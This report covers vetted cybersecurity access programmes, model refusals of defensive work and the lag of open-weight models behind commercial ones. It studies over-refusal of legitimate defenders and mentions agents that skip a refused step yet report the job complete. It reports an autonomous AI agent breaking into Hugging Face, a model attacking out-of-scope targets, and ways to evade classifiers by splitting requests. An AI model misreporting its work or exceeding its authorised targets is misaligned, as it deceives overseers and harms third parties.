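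In August OpenAI reorganised its vetted access into two levels. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Blue gives them the ordinary models without the separate systems that screen cybersecurity requests. The models themselves still refuse nearly all requests for advanced offensive work. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

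Customers need separate approval for Red, even if they already had access to one of OpenAI's earlier permissive models. OpenAI is more cautious about Blue in its troubleshooting guide than in its announcement. The guide warns that some requests may still be blocked or sent to a different model if they look high-risk or ambiguous.

Individual applicants show a government ID and go through an identity check like the ones banks use. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI runs these checks through Persona, an identity-verification company, and also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Large organisations may instead go through a single organisation-wide review. Applicants also make legal statements about how they will use the models, and OpenAI monitors that use.

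Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a physical security key, a device they plug into a computer or tap against a phone. The key works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot collect anything an attacker could reuse. Members who do not use a key fall back to the standard limits, according to *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the technical standard for these keys. Organisations can instead attest that their staff use a phishing-resistant sign-in method, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI launches Advanced Account Security with mandatory phishing resistant auth*, published when an earlier form of the rule began.

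The rule addresses a weakness in any vetting of people. The checks apply to the applicant, but whoever controls the account gets the looser limits. Illegal resellers like those the NCSC described could presumably charge more for an approved account than an ordinary one.

The extra protection is inconvenient. It turns off passwords, sign-in codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email, according to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*. Members have to store their recovery keys safely, because OpenAI's support staff cannot restore a lost account.

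Under OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, rejected applicants cannot retry or appeal, and support staff cannot override or explain a decision. In the summer, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and let them reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

### What changed with Astra

Daybreak had mostly loosened the limits on models that the public already had. With GPT-6 Astra, vetting also affected who got the model first. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in Astra and delayed the release (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*). Daybreak customers got Astra on 3 September, before the general public (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The public version had tighter limits on security work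 (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

OpenAI then trained a specialist version, GPT-6 Cyber, and released it on 5 November to a small group of Red customers. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that, by default, these customers could reach the model through the API only from approved networks. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. In the meantime, it gave them all access to the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, and offered more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Blue.

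GPT-6 Cyber came with more supervision. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) lists further identity and account checks, closer monitoring for rule-breaking by the model, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI for high-risk requests.

OpenAI also tried to make the model safer for customers, since penetration testers have permission to attack only certain systems. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI built a test that gives the model a hard target surrounded by easy ones it must leave alone. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, and in none when OpenAI added its usual safety instructions. OpenAI designed this test around a failure it already knew about, so the results may not predict other kinds of mistakes.

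GPT-6.2 Astra followed later in November, with the same basic division between the public and approved users.

### How the two programmes compare

Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and varies how much its safeguards block. OpenAI varies both the safeguards and the model. The difference affects individuals most, because Anthropic limits them to Defense Access, while OpenAI also considers them for Red.

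| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red |
| Models | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in every tier | Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol, with early access to GPT-6 Astra for some. Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber, with GPT-6 Cyber for some |
| Offensive testing | Organisations only | Organisations and individuals, with separate approval |
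| Sign-in | Multi-factor, and phishing-resistant in every tier from 15 December | Physical key for individuals |
| Review time | Two days for the lowest tier, longer for the others | Varies with the review and set-up |
| After a rejection | New application possible after seven days | No retries or appeals |
| Data | Retention compulsory, with exceptions | Depends on the customer's settings and agreement |

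Google has a comparable scheme, the Fairwind Program. It released its Gemini 4 Argon model to a select group of trusted defenders on 30 September (Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). These users got the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Google planned to release it to developers, businesses and consumers later (Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an article by The Culled Criterion, an AI-assisted news site. Fairwind resembles the early Glasswing more than Daybreak Blue or Defense Access, since its first users were a small chosen group.

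### What the providers keep

A security team's prompts may contain sensitive data, such as its source code, records of an intrusion or details of an unpatched flaw. Providers want to see some of this data because they have turned off other protections for approved users and need to notice if one of them starts doing harm.

Anthropic requires data retention for organisations that join the programme. Those that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can take part without retention, but only for work on their own systems. Anthropic also plans a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

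The requirement also affects which cloud a customer can use. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet let Anthropic's staff review the warnings from automated monitoring, so Anthropic's programme is available there only to organisations with an exemption. A team that does all its computing on Bedrock may therefore have to open an account elsewhere. Both levels of Daybreak are already available through Bedrock, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026).

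OpenAI handles data retention separately from approval. For the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, approval did not change a customer's retention settings, and OpenAI told customers who wanted no retention to raise this before they started. OpenAI does not train its models on conversations from individuals who have turned on the extra account protection.

In late October, OpenAI cast doubt on that promise by telling members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Johnson reported that researchers responded angrily, fearing that OpenAI would use their work to train products that compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then said that members could still opt out of training, and that the company would then use their data only to prevent abuse.

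### Access through a product

A team can also benefit from these models without applying for access. Claude Security, a product for businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, has used Mythos 5 to scan code since August. The user selects the code, and the product returns a list of vulnerabilities, each with its type, severity, confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. The user never gives Mythos instructions, and users who want help applying a fix use the models they already have access to.

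Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains why the company considers access through a product safer than direct access. A malicious user with direct access can keep rephrasing a request, or split it into harmless-looking pieces, until the model helps with an attack. A product that accepts code and returns patches makes this much harder, because the user cannot ask it to turn a flaw into an exploit or plan a route through a network.

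The risk is lower, but a list of flaws and fixes can still help an attacker. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, so the safeguard depends on how well Anthropic can tell who owns the scanned code.

Both providers also let security firms build the models into their own services. OpenAI's partners include consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, and security vendors such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that the partner does not pass its access to the model on to the customer. The partner and customer agree on what to test, and the partner then checks the findings and acts on them. OpenAI thus relies on the partner to supervise work that OpenAI cannot easily judge.

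Anthropic separates these arrangements by how much control the customer has:

- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude and give the customer finished work that they have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, the customer uses software built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for defensive work and requires data retention.
- In an unconstrained product, customers could write their own prompts. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

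A firm in the programme also needs separate approval for each service it offers, which takes about a week. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme if it serves customers without that approval.

Open-source maintainers have some routes of their own. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects that sign up (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, in which experts check the model's findings and test fixes before maintainers decide whether to accept them. By November, Patch the Planet had covered 65 projects and produced 1,885 findings, and maintainers had accepted 458 patches, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

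### How a hospital might apply

A hypothetical hospital has a five-person security team that already uses a public Claude model to sort alerts and review scripts. A supplier warns of a flaw in the server that stores the hospital's X-rays and scans. Taking the server offline would delay treatment, so the team wants to test whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in the hospital's own set-up. The team asks the model for help with the test, but the model blocks the request.

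Validating a vulnerability falls under Defense Access. The five people don't need Specialized Access, even though it sounds suitable for a hospital. It would take longer and is for teams that carry out high-risk attacks on critical systems.

The team should decide which account to use before it applies. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user and the hospital cannot restrict it, so any administrative staff who share the plan would also get the looser limits. The team could instead open a Claude Console account and give access to only five people. Anthropic treats the two accounts as separate organisations, and approval for one does not carry over to the other.

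An account administrator then submits one application for the whole organisation. It must include the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, the administrator's photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and a description of the team's work. The hospital also attests to its security controls. In early December, multi-factor sign-in and weekly replacement of API keys are enough, but stricter rules take effect on the 15th, so it makes little sense to set up keys that will stop working within days.

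Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If it refuses, the hospital can reapply after a week, preferably with better evidence. If it approves, the administrator still has to create a separate workspace, add the five people and switch the programme on. The model will keep blocking them until then, so this setup is one of the first things to check if approval seems to have made no difference.

The approval covers the hospital's own systems. If the same team also handles security for local clinics that are separate organisations, that would probably count as work for customers and need further approval. Records from a medical system may contain patients' details, and Anthropic will retain what the team sends unless an exemption applies. The hospital should therefore remove those details first or ask its data protection staff whether it may share them.

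An application to Daybreak Blue would follow similar steps, probably with a review of the hospital as an organisation. After approval, an administrator turns on Daybreak for a particular project, turns on the model, and creates a new API key. Since OpenAI does not allow retries, the hospital should check its details before it starts. It may get help with the cost, as OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services. Operators of critical infrastructure can register their interest.

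The hospital may also want a full penetration test once a year. Its five-person security team spends its days on alerts and updates, so it is unlikely to have the certificates and past test reports that Red Team Access requires. The team would normally hire an outside firm, which would apply for Red Team Access and for approval to serve clients.

For much of the remaining work, a product may suit the team better. Claude Security would help only with code the hospital has written, and most hospital software comes from suppliers who don't share the source code. A managed service from a security vendor could cover more, including incident response, and the vendor would handle the application for access. If the team wants to use a model directly during an attack, it should apply well in advance, because even a two-day review is too slow once an intruder is inside the network.

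## Why do commercial models refuse defensive work, and how much does vetting change?

The hospital in the example could not test its own server because the model blocked the request. A real company had the same problem in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion. In commercial models, the model's trained refusals and separate classifiers can each stop such work, and approval for vetted access may loosen only one of them.

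### Two layers that stop a request

To train a model to refuse, a provider usually starts with a written policy on what the model should help with. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers then train the model on examples that apply the policy, some from people and some from AI. The model learns what forbidden requests tend to look like, so it also declines some permitted requests that resemble them. The refusal is an ordinary reply, and the user can rephrase and try again.

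Anthropic describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, they check everything the model reads, including every request, file, search result and saved memory. Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger them. Depending on the classifier, the request then goes to a less capable model or stops. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton reproduces a block message from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The message cites an apparent breach of the usage policy, links to the application form for vetted access, and suggests switching models if the problem continues.

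Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups, which SecurityBrief UK lists as prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. On Opus and Sonnet models, its classifiers block prohibited work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic can lift the blocks on high-risk dual-use work for users who apply for vetting, but prohibited work stays blocked for them.

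Attack logs are likely to trigger both layers. A log from a serious intrusion contains the intruder's commands, the exploit code and traces of the machines that controlled the attack. A classifier that checks the whole file will detect real attack material even if the user's question is harmless. The model may also decline because the material resembles requests it learned to refuse. Rephrasing the question probably won't help if the file itself caused the block.

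Malware analysis raises a similar problem. An analyst who wants to know how a malicious program avoids detection has to give the model the program, or at least describe it. The answer helps the analyst write a rule to detect the program, but it could also help the program's author improve it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had caused the intrusion during an internal test.

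Hugging Face had already used language models to help detect the attack. The models sort its security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the intrusion. The security team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The team wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the order of events and identify every credential the intruder had touched.

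The team first tried leading commercial models through their providers' APIs. The analysis required sending large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the company, these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face did not name the models at first. In its longer technical report of 27 July, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

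The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the agents did in hours work that usually takes days. The attack data and the credentials in it also stayed inside the company.

The comparison with "days" is the company's own estimate of how long this work usually takes, so it does not show that GLM-5.2 did the analysis better than commercial models would have without their safeguards. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to switch models mid-investigation, which a small security team probably would not.

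In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also worried that a provider might flag a defender's account during an incident. The team could then lose access for its other work too. Delangue's business depends on open models and he has long opposed restrictions on them, but his motives don't affect the risk he describes.

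The company wrote in its disclosure, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and shared its experience with the providers. It advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, went much further, using the case to argue that American models should not have limits on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty.

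Vetted access might have helped if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now allow incident response at their lowest level of vetting. But in July, Anthropic's programme did not yet cover Fable, so the team would still have faced the normal blocks on that model. Applying during the attack would have been too slow, since Helton waited a few days for approval and the intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI gave Hugging Face vetted access only after the intrusion.

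### How often models refuse defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models refuse defensive work. They used 2,390 prompts that students wrote while under attack in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Because the organisers had authorised the work, the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

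The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. They refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with Claude refusing 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Llama is an open-weight model and still refused some prompts, so running a model on one's own machines does not by itself remove its trained refusals, although the user can modify the model.

Refusals were much more common when a prompt contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". The models refused 30.5% of these prompts and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The rate also varied with the task:

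| Task | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (tightening a system's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis doesn't necessarily contradict the Hugging Face case. The study gave each prompt only one category and checked for log analysis last, so a prompt about malware in a log counted as malware analysis. Asking how to search a log is also very different from submitting thousands of lines of attack commands.

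The listed words explain only a small part of the refusals. Going by the published percentages, about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained one of these words, and those prompts accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The researchers also trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the listed words and the user's claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to react to the subject of a request, so a defender who avoids the word "exploit" may still get a refusal.

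Defenders who explained that they had permission were refused more often. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) or "authorized", and 11.6% of prompts without them. Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons. An explanation may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, and attackers often make such claims falsely to trick models into helping.

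To test whether the phrases themselves were responsible, the researchers removed them from refused prompts and asked again. The refusal rate for this group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this drop could be chance, because a model may answer an unchanged prompt on a second attempt. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation, is even weaker evidence, because the other percentages imply that it comes from only about ten prompts.

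The refusal rates are also likely to be too high. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the program found them in 50%. Some of the phrases, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", can easily appear in a helpful answer. The program would count a model's correct description of a file as "potentially malicious" as a refusal to analyse it, so the malware figure is probably among the most inflated.

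The study cannot show whether newer models refuse defensive work more or less often. Providers have added stricter classifiers as their models have become more capable, which could raise the refusal rate, but they have also worked to reduce wrongful blocks, which could lower it. Anthropic, for example, now considers signs that an account is trustworthy. The Hugging Face case shows that the problem still existed in July 2026. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, in The Batch, describes a more ordinary case, in which the newsletter's team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of its own open-source project. One tool stopped early, and the other proposed continuing with a less capable model. These cases show that refusals of defenders are not limited to 2024 models, but they don't establish how often newer models refuse.

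Refusals may do more damage as defenders give AI agents longer jobs. A person who gets a refusal can reword the request or do the step by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may instead skip the step and report the job as complete. A single refusal can therefore leave a machine exposed without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 12.2% chance of a refusal at each of ten independent steps, it would finish without a refusal 27% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since a model that accepts the first step of a job will often accept the next.

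### Judging a request by its content

If claims of good intent make refusals more likely, a provider could try to ignore such claims. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security firm Irregular, propose judging a request by what the model would actually do. In their example, three leading models were asked to collect files that probably held passwords and then erase the activity logs. The models refused the request with one introduction and accepted it with another. Security experts considered its defensive value limited, so the models were wrong to accept it just because the introduction had changed.

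Linder and colleagues' framework rates each request on five dimensions. One harmless request is to check a file of network traffic against a list of known malicious addresses and write a report on anything suspicious. They rate this request's defensive benefit as "significant" because the check can reveal many kinds of attack. The other ratings below follow from the framework's definitions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating for the traffic check |
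|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user had bad intentions | Negligible |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer demonstrates | About one to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Significant |
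| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this kind of work | Quite common |

A provider then decides which combinations of ratings to allow. The strictest policy that Linder and colleagues illustrate accepts only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would allow the traffic check. Other policies use all five dimensions and allow more or less depending on how much risk the provider accepts.

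The ratings should change little if the file contains real exploit code, as Hugging Face's log did. The model would still produce a timeline and a list of suspicious addresses, neither of which carries out an attack. If the user asked the model to repair the exploit and run it against another company, contribution and risk would both rise sharply. A classifier that responds to dangerous text anywhere in its input can fail to distinguish these two requests.

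Small additions can also change the rating of an ordinary request. In an example from Linder and colleagues, scanning private code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for vulnerabilities contributes minimally. Adding an instruction to write an exploit for each flaw makes the contribution meaningful, and adding an instruction to find and attack targets automates nearly the whole attack.

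Existing lists of attack techniques are often too coarse for this purpose. For example, making a program start automatically counts as the same technique on a Windows computer and on a Cisco network device. Windows administrators do it all the time, and antivirus software is likely to notice abuse. The framework rates it as higher risk on the network device because it is less common there, takes more skill and is harder to detect.

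The framework is not yet ready for use on live traffic. Experts assigned the ratings by hand, and a provider would need a system that assigns them automatically. The experts also sometimes disagreed, particularly about how often legitimate users make a given request. Because the framework rates one prompt at a time, an attacker can evade it by splitting a job into pieces that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as a real case of this, and recommend that providers also monitor series of requests.

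Campbell and colleagues want models to use more of the conversation to reason about what the user is trying to do, but Linder and colleagues think intent is too easy to hide for this to be reliable. Vetted access avoids part of this dispute because the provider checks the user's identity and purpose outside the conversation, where a false claim is harder to make. Linder and colleagues also suggest combining vetting with content limits, so that the limits depend on the user's level of verification.

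### How much approval changes

In August 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal test of how approval affects the most sensitive kinds of security work. The test counts how often a model carries out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one exploit, bypassing a login, and gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Main layers still in place | Requests completed |
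|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | Classifiers and the model's refusals | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | The model's refusals | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Reduced refusals | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Further reduced refusals | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, because the model still declined nearly everything. Almost all of the increase came from training a more permissive model. The earlier permissive model still refused more than four in ten of these requests from approved users, some of whom had complained.

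Daybreak Blue is meant for routine defence, but the test consists of advanced offensive requests. A low score for Blue therefore means that OpenAI's limits work as intended on such requests. The test does not measure how often Blue completes a malware analysis or a patch review.

The benefit of moving from Blue to Red depends on how much advanced work a team does. If 5% of its requests resemble those in the test, and both models handle the rest equally well, Red would complete about 5 more requests in every 100. At a penetration-testing firm where 60% of requests are advanced, it would complete about 56 more. Few company security teams spend most of their time writing exploits, so most would gain far less from Red than the difference between 2% and 95% suggests.

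A model that completes more requests does not necessarily produce better work. In another OpenAI test, models had to find vulnerabilities in a body of code and write useful reports about them. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because some of its reports were shorter and less detailed. A team that mainly reviews its own code may be better off with the ordinary model, even if it qualifies for Red.

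Blue may make a much larger difference to incident response than these completion rates suggest. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifiers Blue removes can block legitimate defensive work. Approval solves most of a team's problem if those classifiers are blocking its attack logs, but if the model itself refuses, the team needs a more permissive model or a different way of asking.

Approved users of Anthropic's models may still run into either layer. Any team that plans to use a commercial model during an incident should therefore test it beforehand with the same account and settings, on realistic material such as the log of an old attack.

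### Why providers accept some wrongful blocks

Classifiers cannot perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so a provider has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately blocks some benign and low-risk requests that are close to forbidden ones, and calls this buffer the "safety margin". A wider margin blocks more legitimate work but gives Anthropic more confidence that harmful requests will not get through. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

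Suppose users send 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. With a narrow margin, the classifier stops 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. That gives 95 correct blocks and 999 wrongful ones, so about nine in ten blocks affect legitimate users even though the classifier is fairly accurate. A wider margin that stops 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others would catch 4 more malicious requests but block about 4,000 more legitimate ones.

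The wider margin is worthwhile in this example only if a successful malicious request does about 1,000 times as much damage as a wrongful block. That ratio is conceivable for cyberattacks. Linder and colleagues point out that a small share of attacks causes a large share of the total harm, and most wrongful blocks delay the user by a few minutes. Anthropic made a similar argument for its biology classifiers, accepting the many wrongful blocks it expected because misuse could be catastrophic.

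The calculation also supports looser limits for vetted users. If only 10 of 100,000 requests from approved users are malicious, the wider margin catches less than one additional malicious request and still wrongly blocks about 4,000 legitimate ones. The wider margin would be justified only if a malicious request did about 10,000 times as much damage as a wrongful block. This assumes that the vetting works and that attackers do not take over approved accounts.

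Critics can challenge estimates of both the harm that blocks prevent and the harm that wrongful blocks cause. A block prevents harm only if the attacker cannot easily get similar help elsewhere, and the NCSC has found attackers using open models and illegally resold access. The damage from a wrongful block varies widely. A developer who has to wait a day loses little, but a security team that cannot read its logs during an intrusion may give the intruder more time to do harm. A provider that sets one margin for all users treats these cases alike.

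Providers also have to consider how governments will react if their safeguards fail. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that someone had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Forlini reported that the administration also initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. A provider can temporarily lose the right to sell its model if its safety margin is too narrow, while too wide a margin mostly drives some customers to competitors or open-weight models.

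## How capable are open-weight models at security work?

When commercial models blocked its investigation, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. How much capability a team loses by switching depends on the task. In simulated attacks, the best open-weight models perform about as well as the leading commercial models from four to seven months earlier. There is less evidence on defensive work, and it comes mostly from companies that sell security software.

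### How AISI measures the lag

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and commercial models on security tasks. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). The easiest 18 tasks need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually need more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

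To calculate the lag, AISI finds the commercial model with the most similar results and counts the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

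DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for security even at release.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. The results were similar in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), where the model solved some difficult self-contained tasks but completed none of the long attack scenarios, although it often got through the early stages. Irregular placed its overall ability near that of Opus 4.6, with lower reliability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a similar estimate in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

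A lag given in months applies to the day the open-weight model came out. If a model is four months behind in June and nobody releases a better open-weight one, the lag is six months by August. The same lag also means a larger difference in ability when commercial models improve quickly, as they did in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

CAISI measured the difference in July on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%.

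CAISI turned off the commercial models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the public versions may do less. In a separate check on ten exploit-writing tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused. A team without vetted access may therefore get more help with exploit writing from the open-weight model, even though it is less capable.

The open-weight models also cost less. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on short tasks that both always solved. These prices are for hosted models, so they do not show what a team would spend running the models on its own hardware.

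### Did the lag change in the autumn?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but "significantly below" the newest commercial models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

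On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed one of its ten runs, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's earlier tests, so by AISI's method Kimi K3 was only about five months behind. The gap in steps is large because commercial models improved a great deal in those five months.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back its weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, which combines several security benchmarks. Barry calculates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best commercial models reached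 that score six to seven months earlier.

Open-weight models may trail closed models by more in security than in other areas. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open models have lagged by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index since January.

The latest test covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October and published as open weights in November. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. One of these networks, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine and does not allow weaker login methods (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro took over this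 network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A difference of one run is too small to show which model is better.

AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi refused no requests. Before releasing Kimi, Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The test may therefore understate what Kimi could do with further training. The reduction could also make Kimi less useful to defenders who need to validate a flaw.

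| Open-weight model | Test | Closest commercial match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 (February) | About 5 months |
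| GLM-5.3 (August) | Epoch AI's security index | Best commercial score at the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | Three new simulated networks | Mythos 5 (June) | 4 to 5 months |

AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The tests do not show that it has clearly narrowed or widened since July, but they differ too much to reveal a change of a month or two.

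They also cannot yet show how far open-weight models trail the autumn's commercial releases. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every run that finished. OpenAI's approved customers got access to Astra on 3 September. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. If none has done so by the summer, the lag will have grown.

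### Tests of defensive work

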